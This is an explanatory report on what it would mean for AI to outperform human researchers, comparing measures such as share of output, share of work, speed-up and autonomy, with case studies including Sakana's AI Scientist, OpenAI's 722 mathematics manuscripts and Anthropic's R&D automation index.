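# What counts as AI outperforming humans at scientific research

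## What a comparison between AI and human researchers has to specify

Scientific research means establishing things that nobody knew before. For most of its history, people did the reasoning and used machines to measure and calculate. Artificial intelligence (AI) has blurred that division. Large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can search the literature, write and run code, propose hypotheses and draft papers. Some people who build or study them believe that AI already outperforms human scientists or soon will.

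The claim that AI outperforms humans at scientific research has no settled meaning. It can refer to the number of papers AI writes, the hours of labour it takes over, or the pace of a whole field. Testing any of these requires an operational definition, a statement of what one would observe or measure if the claim were true. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI timelines on the blog Planned Obsolescence, estimates that a different definition can easily double or triple the median forecast of someone who expects powerful AI within a few years. Forecasting questions therefore include resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether the event has happened.

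### Research as a chain of steps

Research involves choosing a question, designing a study to answer it, carrying it out, analysing the data, checking whether the answer holds and reporting it. For example, a chemist who wants to know why a catalyst fails after a week lists the likely causes, plans trials to distinguish between them, runs the trials, analyses the measurements, repeats any run that gave a surprising result and writes the paper. The answer often leads her back to the first step. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, includes this loop in his definition of AI Scientists, machines that form hypotheses, deduce the consequences, run experiments, interpret the results and revise their beliefs.

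How research is divided into stages is a matter of convention. *A Survey of AI Scientists* (2025) divides it into six, starting with searching the literature. The research institute Epoch AI makes a much finer division of AI R&D, the research and engineering by which people (and now AI systems) build and improve AI. Its *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* splits the workflow of a leading AI company into six categories and more than sixty tasks. It rates how far AI automates each task, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no human in the loop).

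An AI system may carry out one step of the research process or most of them. King separates assistants that work under close human direction from "agentic" systems, which plan and run computational research in many steps, and from self-driving laboratories, which choose and perform physical experiments within a fixed domain. A program may predict protein structures better than any chemist, but people gave it the problem, picked its training data and fixed the measure of success. Outperforming people at this one task is a much smaller achievement than outperforming them at science.

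### The choices behind a comparison

A comparison must first specify what to count. Papers are the easiest thing to count, but they are a poor measure of knowledge. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) lists the ways a machine-written manuscript can fall short of a discovery: it may beat only a weak baseline, rest on a run that nobody can reproduce, cite a paper that does not exist, or report the one lucky result out of many attempts. Most of these faults also occur in human papers. A stricter count includes only sound results, meaning those that survive checking by proof, replication or expert scrutiny, but it still gives a minor lemma the same weight as a new law of nature. Importance is harder to agree on than correctness, and RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025) predicts a long dispute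 over it.

The next choice is the comparator, the person or group the AI is measured against. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in choosing experiments, instead recruited people with research experience directly related to each task, had at least two of them attempt it, and took the best attempt as the human score. The same AI system could beat the first comparator and lose to the second. "The average researcher" lies somewhere between them, and exactly where depends on whether the term means everyone with a doctorate or the people who publish in the subfield.

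The humans in a comparison may also use AI. Participants in *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests the ability to build AI agents, could use an AI coding assistant. *TasteVal* gave its experts the same AI coder as the systems it tested but did not let them use AI to design or interpret experiments. Comparisons with and without AI assistance are both informative, because a system that loses to a researcher with an AI assistant may still beat the same researcher without one.

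A comparison also has to specify what help people give the AI. Research is human-directed if people choose the question, steer the work or select the results. It is autonomous if AI goes from choosing the question to a checked result without human decisions along the way. Selection is the easiest form of human direction to overlook, but someone who runs a system a hundred times and publishes the best run has made a scientific decision, even if she didn't edit the code.

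The meaning of "autonomous" varies across the literature. Ding and colleagues apply it to any system that picks its own next action within at least one stage of research, so an agent that only searches the literature can qualify. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) grades systems on five levels according to who controls the workflow, who executes the tasks and who validates the outcome. At its middle level, AI does substantial work while people keep the authority to accept or reject it. King's scale, which runs from 0 to 5, likewise records what people still do. It doesn't measure merit, so a system that makes a trivial finding on its own can be rated more autonomous than one that makes a major finding under human direction.

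A comparison also has to specify how many hours and how much money and computing power each side gets. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, requires any report with a human baseline to state at least how long the people had and what resources they could use. These limits can determine which side does better. When *PaperBench* (2025) set people and o1, an OpenAI model long since superseded, to replicate published AI research, o1 led early and the people overtook it after 24 hours. If a comparison fixes only the hours, spending can still differ, and the side that can put more copies or staff to work at once has an advantage. Fixing only the money favours whichever side is cheaper.

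Finally, a comparison has to specify the field, because results are easier to check in some fields than in others. In mathematics, a proof assistant, a program that verifies each step of a formal proof, can settle whether a result is correct. In biology, someone has to run the experiment, which may take months. Some questions can be judged only by expert opinion. A machine that easily generates many candidates has its greatest advantage where they are also easy to check, so outperforming humans in number theory is weak evidence that it would do so in ecology. AI R&D is one of the easier fields to check, since outsiders can often inspect the code, the experiments and the write-up.

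### An invented field

A hypothetical case shows how much the answers can differ. A field has 1,000 researchers who publish 2,000 papers a year, 1,000 of them sound, so the average researcher contributes two papers and one sound result. AI then adds 6,000 papers a year, 600 of them sound, and people pose all the questions. The example assumes for now that the researchers carry on as before.

In a hypothetical field, AI has written 6,000 of the year's 8,000 papers, or 75%. Only one in ten AI papers holds up, compared with one in two human papers, so AI accounts for 600 of the 1,600 sound results, or 37.5%. A newspaper could accurately report that AI produces three quarters of the field's research or that people still make most of the discoveries, depending on whether it counted papers or sound results.

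The numbers so far don't show how much of the work AI did. Suppose that in its own papers AI designs the study, carries it out, analyses it and writes the report, while people choose the question and check the answer. Suppose also that the researchers use no AI in their own papers. At six steps per paper, the field performs 48,000 steps a year, and AI performs 24,000 of them, or half. This measure fully counts the work in the 5,400 unsound AI papers. It also treats all steps as equal, although choosing a question may take an afternoon and carrying out the study a year. Weighting each step by the hours a person would need for it would change AI's share.

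Total sound output has risen from 1,000 to 1,600, so on the assumptions made so far, the field moves 1.6 times as fast as it would have without AI. But somebody has to check those 6,000 papers. If checking them leaves researchers time to produce only 700 sound results, the total falls to 1,300 and the field moves 1.3 times as fast. AI's share of the sound results rises from 38% to 46%, even though the benefit to the field has shrunk.

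Duplicated work also reduces the gain. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) points out that a factory with twice the inputs can make twice the goods, but two research teams that do the same work produce almost nothing more than one team would, because a second copy of an idea is nearly worthless. Adding researchers speeds up research only to the extent that they can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results. If 200 of the 600 sound AI results in the invented field duplicate what the human researchers found that year, the field has 1,400 distinct results and the factor drops from 1.6 to 1.4. Some steps also have to wait for earlier ones, however many researchers there are.

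None of the 600 results is an autonomous discovery, because people posed every question. Producing more sound results this way would not change that.

### Why "one AI researcher" has no natural size

Whether AI in this field matches the average researcher depends on how many workers it is counted as, if the comparison uses the obvious method of dividing its sound results by the number of AI workers. Its 600 sound results average 0.6 per worker if it is counted as 1,000 workers, which is below the human mean of 1. The same results average 1 per worker if it is counted as 600 workers, and 6 if it is counted as 100.

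Human researchers are easy to count when calculating output per researcher, because each has one body and a limited working week and cannot create and delete copies of herself. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) consider the problem of counting AIs in law, where a court may need to know which AI caused the damage. They imagine a household AI agent that launches seventeen copies of itself to fix a slow internet connection, and ask whether the result is one agent or eighteen. The copies start out identical, then take on separate tasks. Some use models from other companies, and some disappear once the job is done.

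Philosophers have offered several candidates for the unit. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), drawing on David Chalmers, discusses the model itself, the hardware that runs it over some period, the model as it runs on a single conversation, and the thread of a conversation even where it passes from one model to another. A single worker could have written all 6,000 papers in the invented field if the unit is the model, but there may have been many thousands of workers if it is the conversation. None of these candidates corresponds to a year of a scientist's labour, whatever their merits as accounts of minds.

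Forecasters usually take a more practical approach. *Counting AGIs*, a forum post about future systems able to do virtually anything a human professional can, divides the available computing power by the computing power needed to run one system. The second number is hard to estimate. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, by Epoch AI, makes a similar calculation for GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, counting only tasks the model could already perform. GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through roughly 240,000 tokens, which makes GPT-5 equal to 80 million workers. On software tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 uses between 100,000 and 1 million tokens, which makes it equal to between 2.4 million and 24 million workers. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by an estimate of the human brain's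 gives about 100,000 workers. The largest of these estimates is 800 times the smallest, even though all of them describe the same company at the same time.

The size of an AI workforce also depends on how the count treats speed. In AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about rapid AI progress, a leading company runs about 1 million AI copies at 50 times human thinking speed. That is 1 million workers if each copy counts as one, or 50 million if each counts as 50. The number also depends on the model. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on the most advanced models, or billions on efficient open ones.

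A comparison can avoid counting AI workers by setting the same task, with a stated budget, for the AI and a specified human. The result then holds for that budget. Cotra instead asks what a field would lose if either the AI or the people disappeared. In the invented field, removing AI would cut sound output from 1,600 to 1,000, a loss of 37.5%, while removing the people would cut it to zero because nobody would be left to pose questions. The two losses add up to more than 100%, which can happen whenever each side depends on the other. Cotra calls AI "adequate" in a field once it can make some progress there without any people, which AI in the invented field cannot yet do.

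### Five definitions

The example separates five things that people may mean when they say that AI outperforms human researchers.

| Definition | What it measures | In the invented field |
|---|---|---|
| Share of output | The fraction of a field's papers, proofs or sound results that AI produced | 75% of papers; 37.5% of sound results |
| Share of work | The fraction of research tasks or effort that AI carried out, whatever came of it | 50%, if AI does four of the six steps in its own papers and all steps count equally |
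| Speed-up | How many times faster research advances with AI than it would have without it | 1.6, if researchers lose no time and no results repeat |
| Parity | Whether AI does as well as a stated human researcher on the same work under stated conditions | Undecided: 0.6 or 6 sound results per AI worker, against 1 per person |
| Autonomous discovery | Sound results that AI reached, from choosing the question to the final check, without human decisions on the way | None |

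## The share of research output that AI produces

If AI produces A items in a field over some period and people produce H, AI's share of output is A / (A + H). Nearly all the disagreement is about what counts as an item and who produced it.

AI's share of research output can approach 100% even if human output stays the same. In the invented field again, 1,000 researchers publish 2,000 papers a year, 1,000 of them sound. If AI adds 18,000 papers and 1% of them are sound, it has written 90% of the field's papers but only 180 of its 1,180 sound ones, or about 15%.

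The share also rises if people produce less, as happened in the invented field when checking AI papers took up the researchers' time, so it is hard to interpret without the totals.

### What to count

Where proofs exist, they are a better unit to count than papers, because a proof either works or doesn't. But proofs can also be hard to count, since one theorem can have several proofs and an author can split a long argument into a main paper and several companion papers.

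Citation counts reflect what AI papers cite as well as what human researchers think matters. If every paper in the original example (2,000 by people and 6,000 by AI) cites 20 others, the AI papers make 120,000 of the 160,000 citations. If a third of those go to other AI papers, AI work receives 25% of all citations in the field even if no human author cites it.

Counting only sound results avoids this, but a result also has to be new. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems, questions left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that all ten solutions came from existing papers. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, explained that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't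 know of a solution. GPT-5's search was still useful, since Bloom had missed those papers, but literature search belongs under share of work.

The strictest numerator includes only results that other researchers go on to use. Such use is the best evidence that a result was worth having, but it takes years to observe. It also depends on whether anyone wants to use the result, which came into question in mathematics in 2026.

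All of these counts need a rule for joint work. Suppose that in each of 100 papers, AI proved one lemma out of ten and people did everything else. If AI gets credit only for papers it produced entirely, it gets credit for none. If credit is split by lemma, it gets the equivalent of ten papers. If every paper with an AI contribution counts, it gets all 100. Headlines about "AI-assisted" research are usually based on the last rule, though the rule often isn't stated.

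### Weighting by importance

Giving important results more weight would address the problem of counting minor and major results alike, but AI's share then depends heavily on the weights. Suppose that ten of the 1,000 sound human results in the original example are major, and that the other 990 and all 600 AI results are minor. If a major result counts as much as 100 minor ones, AI's share falls from 37.5% to 23%. If it counts as much as 1,000, the share falls to 5%.

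No measurement can determine which weight is right. Prizes, expert ratings and citations after ten years all record what people think of a result, so weighting brings back the human judgement that counting was supposed to replace. According to Quanta Magazine, Bloom started his list of Erdős problems partly in the hope that modern techniques would clear away the more obscure ones and leave a core of interesting ones. In a tally of solved problems, fifty solutions to obscure problems would count the same as fifty solutions to problems in the core.

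People's rating of a problem can also change once AI solves it. Mathematicians rate a problem highly partly because skilled people have failed to solve it. If a model solves it in an afternoon, some will conclude, perhaps rightly, that it was easier than it looked. A forecaster who weights results by these ratings should fix the weights before the results come in.

### AI-written text is a different quantity

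AI's share of research output has been measured best for writing. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) looked for words, such as "delves", that suddenly became more common in biomedical abstracts after ChatGPT appeared. They estimated that language models had processed at least 13.5% of the abstracts published in 2024. The true figure could be higher, because authors who edit carefully remove the words this method detects.

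The 13.5% estimate concerns the use of AI in writing abstracts, though it is sometimes quoted as the share of the science that AI did. If a biologist spends three years on an experiment and then asks a chatbot to tidy her English, the abstract is AI-edited but the finding is entirely human. AI can also produce the findings in papers that people help write. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten AI-generated results in mathematics and theoretical computer science. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, its staff helped prepare the manuscripts, while its system generated the mathematical arguments. A vocabulary test on such papers could easily miss that AI had produced the findings.

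Growth in conference submissions is even weaker evidence. Machine learning conferences were already growing quickly before chatbots were widely used, and submission totals don't show whether a further rise comes from more researchers, faster writing, or papers produced entirely by AI.

### The AI Scientist and its workshop paper

The AI Scientist was built to produce whole papers, including the findings. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a pipeline of language models that turns a broad topic in machine learning into a finished manuscript. The researchers are from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and from universities in Britain and Canada.

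The system first builds an archive of research ideas, each with a hypothesis and an experimental plan. It searches the literature for each idea and discards any that too closely resemble published work. Then it writes and runs code. In the more open-ended of its two versions, the experiments form a tree in which each node is one attempt and can run for at most an hour. If the code crashes, or a second model finds a fault in the plots, the system labels the attempt as buggy. It then chooses whether to repair a buggy attempt or build on a working one.

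The tree grows in four stages. The system gets a basic version working, tunes its settings, runs the main experiments and finally removes components one at a time to see what each contributed. After each stage, a model picks the best attempt as the starting point for the next. The system keeps notes in the style of a laboratory journal and uses them to fill in a blank conference template. It adds citations over 20 rounds of searching. An "Automated Reviewer", also made from language models, then scores the paper.

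For the test on human reviewers, the team submitted three manuscripts, with the organisers' agreement, to a workshop at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine learning conferences. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers under review came from an AI but not which ones. One of the three manuscripts received scores of 6, 7 and 6, an average of 6.33, which was above the workshop's average acceptance threshold. The other two fell below it. The organisers said that they would in all likelihood have accepted the highest-scoring manuscript, but the team withdrew it, as it had decided in advance to do with any AI paper that passed review.

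The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, and Sakana AI reports that the successful paper scored higher than 55% of the human-authored papers. The main ICLR conference accepted 32% of submissions that year, and the team's own researchers judged that none of the three papers would have met its standard.

One success in three attempts is too little data to estimate reliably how often the system succeeds. The usual 95% confidence interval for its acceptance rate runs from about 1% to 91%, so the system could match the average human submitter or fail nearly every time. The three papers also weren't a random sample. People selected the most promising outputs at each stage, checking that the idea suited the workshop, that the code did what the paper claimed and that the formatting was correct. Lu and colleagues correctly point out that the system would have produced the same three papers without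 this filtering, at a higher total cost because it would have produced others too. Including those other papers would probably have lowered the acceptance rate.

In this test, AI produced 3 of the 43 papers under review, or 7%, and perhaps 1 of the roughly 30 that would be accepted at a 70% acceptance rate. These shares don't measure how much AI could have produced, because the team chose to submit only three papers to one workshop. Someone less restrained could have submitted 300 and become the largest contributor to the proceedings even with a low success rate, while burdening the reviewers.

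Passing peer review is also weak evidence that a paper is sound. Workshop reviewers rarely rerun a paper's experiments, and they disagree with each other. Lu and colleagues cite an experiment in which the machine learning conference NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees, and one committee rejected 52% of the papers that the other had accepted. A single acceptance is therefore partly luck, for human authors as well as AI.

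The Automated Reviewer has a different weakness, which is leniency. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on accepted and rejected papers, is about the same as that of human reviewers. On ICLR papers from 2025, which it couldn't have seen in training, it scored 66%, the same as the human committees. But it would have accepted 52% of the papers that the conference rejected, while a second human committee accepted only 17% of the first committee's rejects. The team used the tool mainly to show that newer models write better papers, and a lenient reviewer can still detect that trend. But using it to count the publishable papers AI produces would include many that a conference would reject.

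The workshop test shows that by 2025 an AI system could take a broad theme and produce a paper that reviewers who knew to look for machine-written work rated slightly above the middle of a modest field. The system used models that are now well behind the frontier. Its common faults included naive ideas, code that didn't implement the main idea correctly, and inaccurate citations. Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes, but measuring how many fewer would require a new test with more than three papers.

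### The 722 mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, a month after it claimed that the same model had solved a case of the Navier–Stokes problem. The release is the largest single addition to AI's research output in any science so far, and it shows that the same set of files can be counted in many ways when calculating AI's share.

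According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the 722 manuscripts fall into 372 families, each of which may include a main result and companion arguments, consequences or alternative proofs. The number of manuscripts is therefore nearly twice the number of separate questions. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service.

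Many of the manuscripts come with proofs written in Lean, a widely used proof assistant. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that, according to the repository, about 42% of the main results have such proofs. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* puts the number of formalised results at 300. The two figures roughly agree if each manuscript counts as one main result, since 42% of the 722 manuscripts is 303.

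The model attempted roughly 4,000 problems. Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives a success rate of about 9%, but this figure is rough. OpenAI published the results that it considered significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, so the model may have solved others. Some of the published results are also only partial solutions. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems on which the model failed. That would help people measure the system's ability, but it wouldn't change AI's share of output, because nobody counts the problems that human mathematicians fail to solve either.

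Outsiders can't rerun the attempt because OpenAI didn't name the model or publish the prompts, though it did estimate the computing power. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, a panel of mathematicians that OpenAI helped set up and then consulted, had urged AI companies to disclose all three.

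OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October, a day after their release, because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 more to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. Infobae, relaying *Scientific American*, credits outside experts with noticing the sign error, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays OpenAI's statement that it discovered the issues in an internal audit. The Fakti.bg article also cites a company representative as saying that OpenAI had released about half of the results without full verification.

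Three of the 722 manuscripts (0.4%) had been withdrawn, but hardly anyone had read most of them by then, so the error rate could be higher. On the evidence from October, between about 300 and 719 of the manuscripts have a sound main result. The lower figure assumes that only the formalised ones hold up. Sutherland expects most to be correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones, which seems a reasonable guess.

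Mathematicians who looked at individual papers judged them differently. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the texts as AI rubbish and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the papers he looked at cited other authors better. Tom's Hardware reports that researchers who spoke to *The Verge* found nonsensical explanations and some results that other people had already proved. These rediscovered results should be excluded from the numerator even if their proofs are flawless, for the same reason as the ten Erdős problems of 2025.

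Mathematicians publish tens of thousands of papers a year, so by count the whole release is at most a few per cent of the field's annual output. Its share could be much larger if papers were weighted by importance. The manuscripts include claimed proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which computational problems are hard even to solve approximately, and of an answer to the free group factor problem, open since the 1940s. Another claims that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are spread out, has no zero with a real part above 7/8. Earlier work had ruled out only a region near 1 that gets ever thinner. The Riemann hypothesis places all the relevant zeros on the line where the real part is 1/2.

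Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* quotes a post by Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, who wrote that the zeta result would be "an instant Fields Medal" if it came from a human. The Fields Medal is the best-known prize in mathematics. If that result and two or three others survive scrutiny, a panel asked to weigh the year's mathematics by importance might well give AI the largest share, even though AI produced only a few per cent of the papers. Counting papers may therefore understate AI's contribution to mathematics in 2026, whereas it overstated AI's contribution in the invented field.

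### Whether a solved problem is the right unit

Many mathematicians object to counting solved problems. In September, after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 leading mathematicians published an open letter called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Hindustan Times describes them as Fields Medal winners. They argue that mathematicians want understanding, and that solving problems is only a proxy for it. Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians* quotes their warning that mass production of true/false statements "could destroy fertile ground instead of breathing life into new ideas".

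The letter also says that AI companies rush to announce solutions, without taking the time to write them up properly, isolate the new methods or cite earlier work. Mathematicians then have to develop the ideas and connect them to the rest of the subject, and the letter argues that without people willing to do that, AI-conceived ideas would never become "fully alive". The signatories accept that AI could enhance and speed up real mathematical study, but they object to what the companies are optimising for.

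The Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, issued a harsher statement after the October release. The association rejected OpenAI's claim to have advanced the subject and called the release "a demonstration of power", according to The Indian Express' *'Mathematicians did not ask for this'*. It also urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, shared the statement. TechRadar's *Has OpenAI started the 'mathpocalypse'?* presents it as Tao's own call for colleagues to abandon their projects with the company, but the words quoted are the association's.

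Tao has been friendlier to AI than the association has. The Decoder reported in 2025 that he thought AI was most immediately useful for speeding up tedious tasks such as literature searches. He also thought it could help to "industrialize" mathematics, though human experts would still need to review the results and fit them into the subject. Klowden and Tao (2026) note in *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* that people often question the rapid development of AI tools because the tools consume finite resources and threaten the livelihoods of the skilled people they appear to replace.

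The natural reply to the letter is that a correct proof counts however someone found it. Kontorovich's remark relies on this principle, since it judges the zeta result by the standard a human author would face. The four-colour theorem is a precedent. Mathematicians accept it even though its 1976 proof used a computer to check far more cases than anyone could by hand, and few would say the proof taught them why four colours are enough.

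The reply works if we count sound results. A theorem with a valid proof belongs in the numerator even if its discovery gave nobody any insight. The letter's objection is stronger against the stricter count, which includes only results that others use. An incomprehensible proof can settle a question, and other people can build on the theorem, but they can't borrow the proof's methods. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the AI paper on one of his favourite problems. If that experience is typical, AI's share of sound results in mathematics could be much larger than its share of results that others use, at least until a person or a later model explains the proofs.

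Counting AI's share of research output also requires an assumption about who deserves credit, which is a separate dispute. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which a working group of mathematicians released in June 2026, criticizes models for often returning outputs without properly citing the human work they draw on. Howlett's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports similar objections from mathematicians to the company's approach in its ten August results. OpenAI holds that claiming human authorship for a proof that AI generated entirely would misrepresent how the result came about. Both sides want honest attribution, but they differ on how much of an AI proof belongs to the people whose published ideas went into it.

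### What it costs to check

A result can be reported as sound only after someone has checked it. If a competent referee needed one week for each of the 722 manuscripts, which is optimistic for the hard ones, checking them all would take about 15 years of full-time work. Each paper took around three hours of computing to produce. Checking them would also take up time that the referees would otherwise spend proving theorems.

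In mathematics, Lean can do much of the checking. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, that the result is new and that it matters, but this is less work than checking a long proof line by line.

Translating a proof into Lean can be a large project. An OpenAI model's proof about the Erdős unit distance conjecture was 18 pages long, and Epoch AI reports that the formal version needed 1.2 million lines of code, or about 67,000 lines per page. Most of the extra length came from a deep earlier result that the proof relied on and that nobody had yet formalised. Later proofs should take less work, because they can reuse anything already in the library. AI can also do the translation. OpenAI reported that formalising and verifying its Navier–Stokes proof took 17 hours, compared with 88 hours to find it.

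Machine learning research has no equivalent of Lean, but anyone with the code and enough computing power can rerun an experiment. This takes little computing time for a system like The AI Scientist, where a single attempt runs for at most an hour. Rerunning the code will catch an invented number, but it won't show whether the method works on other data or whether the comparison was fair, so an expert still has to judge the experiment's design.

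Laboratory science is slower because checking a result takes another experiment. Suppose an AI system gives 100 candidates to the chemist whose catalyst fails after a week, and predicts that they will last longer. Each trial has to run for at least a week, and she wants three trials per candidate because reactors vary. With one reactor, that takes at least 300 weeks, or nearly six years. She can buy more reactors, but more computing won't shorten each trial. If a trial fails, she also has to work out whether the prediction was wrong or the reactor leaked, whereas a gap in a proof doesn't depend on who checks it or what equipment they use.

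Differences in how quickly results can be checked will distort comparisons between fields. AI's share of sound results can be known within months in mathematics, while most AI-generated claims in chemistry or biology may remain unchecked for years. A low confirmed share in biology could mean that AI is bad at biology or that nobody has run the experiments yet.

Random sampling would help in any field, but surprisingly, nobody seems to have tried it on the October release. About 420 of the manuscripts have no Lean proof. If referees checked 50 of those at random and found that 40 were sound, the estimated sound fraction would be 80%, give or take 11 percentage points. This would take about one year of refereeing, instead of eight or nine for all 420. The sampling would have to account for papers that depend on one another, since a single wrong sign invalidated three of them. People now read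 the papers that interest them or look suspicious, so the errors they find can't be generalized to the rest.

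## The share of research work that AI carries out

AI's share of research work is calculated in the same way as its share of output, but with amounts of work in place of items. It includes refereeing, failed experiments, literature searches and bug fixes. A referee who spends a year checking 50 mathematics manuscripts has done a year of research work, even though she has added no theorems. Choosing a unit is difficult because work can be measured in tasks, hours, words or lines of code, and there is no fixed rate for converting one into another.

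AI's share of the work on a project can differ widely from its share of the output. Suppose a project would take a team 1,000 hours without AI, and AI does the work of 900 of those hours. AI has done 90% of the work even if the project produces no results. On another project, a model might suggest the key lemma in an afternoon after people had worked on the theorem for three years. AI's share of the work would be tiny, though many mathematicians would give it a large share of the credit.

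Most of the data comes from AI companies, whose researchers do nearly everything on computers and whose agents leave logs. The companies also decide what to publish. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes the public evidence on the automation of AI R&D as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

### Epoch AI's list of tasks

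Measuring the share of research work that AI does requires a list of the tasks involved. Economists who study automation usually start from O\*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 American jobs into tasks. Its closest match to a researcher at an AI company is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", whose first listed task is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving computer hardware and software. Epoch AI objects that this describes almost everything an AI engineer does, so it can't show which parts of the job AI has taken over.

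Epoch's own list, published in June 2026, sorts its sixty-odd tasks into six phases:

- Decide what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources.
- Design research ideas and engineering specifications.
- Build code and datasets.
- Run training and evaluations, and keep the hardware and the public service working.
- Analyse experiments, models and outside work.
- Communicate findings, feedback and decisions.

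Each phase has inputs and outputs. The Run phase, for example, might start with a new benchmark and its supporting software and end with a set of scores. One of its three parts is monitoring, which involves watching training and evaluation runs, catching problems as they emerge and correcting faulty runs.

The list splits a task whenever AI would plausibly take over its parts at very different times. It divides work more finely where the work depends on taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a training recipe, because people disagree about how well AI can do this. That is sensible, but it affects any percentage calculated from the list. Suppose AI leads 15 of 60 tasks, or 25%. If somebody splits five of the remaining tasks into three each, the list grows to 70 tasks and AI's share falls to 21%, even though AI is doing the same work as before.

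The table applies each of Epoch AI's automation levels to the job of watching over a training run; the examples are invented.

| Level | Epoch AI's description, shortened | Example: watching over a training run |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | AI adds nothing | An engineer watches the model's error rate herself |
| AL1 | Marginal: handy for lookups or polishing, but the work doesn't change | She asks a chatbot what an error message means |
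| AL2 | Assists: speeds up parts of the task while a person mostly drives and reviews everything | AI writes a script that plots the error rate, and she reads the plots and finds the fault |
| AL3 | Collaborates: does large chunks under close direction while a person makes the calls | AI searches the logs and codes the fix she chooses, and she decides when to restart |
| AL4 | Leads: completes most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises and approves | She asks AI to keep the run healthy, and it diagnoses the fault, prepares a fix and asks her to approve it |
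| AL5 | Autonomous: works end to end with little or no human involvement | AI finds the fault, repairs it and restarts the run while she sleeps |

The boundary between AL3 and AL4 matters most for the figures companies have published. At AL3 a person coordinates the task and delegates parts of it to AI, while at AL4 AI coordinates the task and the person corrects it when needed. An engineer could move from AL3 to AL4 just by trusting the system more.

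Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective. It also warns that a list of tasks that people do now may not reflect how AI would do research. For instance, human researchers write memos to summarise their findings, but AI systems might share information another way. Memo writing could then stay at AL2 forever without slowing research down.

### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Epoch AI rated types of task by what it thought current AI could do. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, applied this scale to its own internal work. Its September 2026 post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, presents the result as one of three measurements for the public to follow. The other two cover the oversight of AI agents and the allocation of computing power.

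Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic based the index on records of work in Slack, its workplace chat system, and other internal documentation. Anthropic's own models then rated how far AI had automated the work, on a scale from AL0 to AL5. The headline figure is the percentage of the work rated AL4, the level at which Claude "leads".

Anthropic says Claude led 26% of its AI R&D work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. The 90% includes the 26% that Claude led (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). So at least 64% was at AL3, and less than 10% was at AL2 or below.

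The press sometimes treated 26% as the share of the work Claude does. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* is one example. But Claude also does large chunks of the work at AL3, and people still do some of the work at AL4. Converting the levels into a share of work requires guessing how much AI does at each one, and the published figures are compatible with all three of the following sets of guesses. If AI does 80% of the work at AL4, 50% at AL3 and 20% below that, its total share is about 55%. Lower guesses of 60%, 30% and 5% give about 35%, and higher ones of 90%, 70% and 30% give about 71%.

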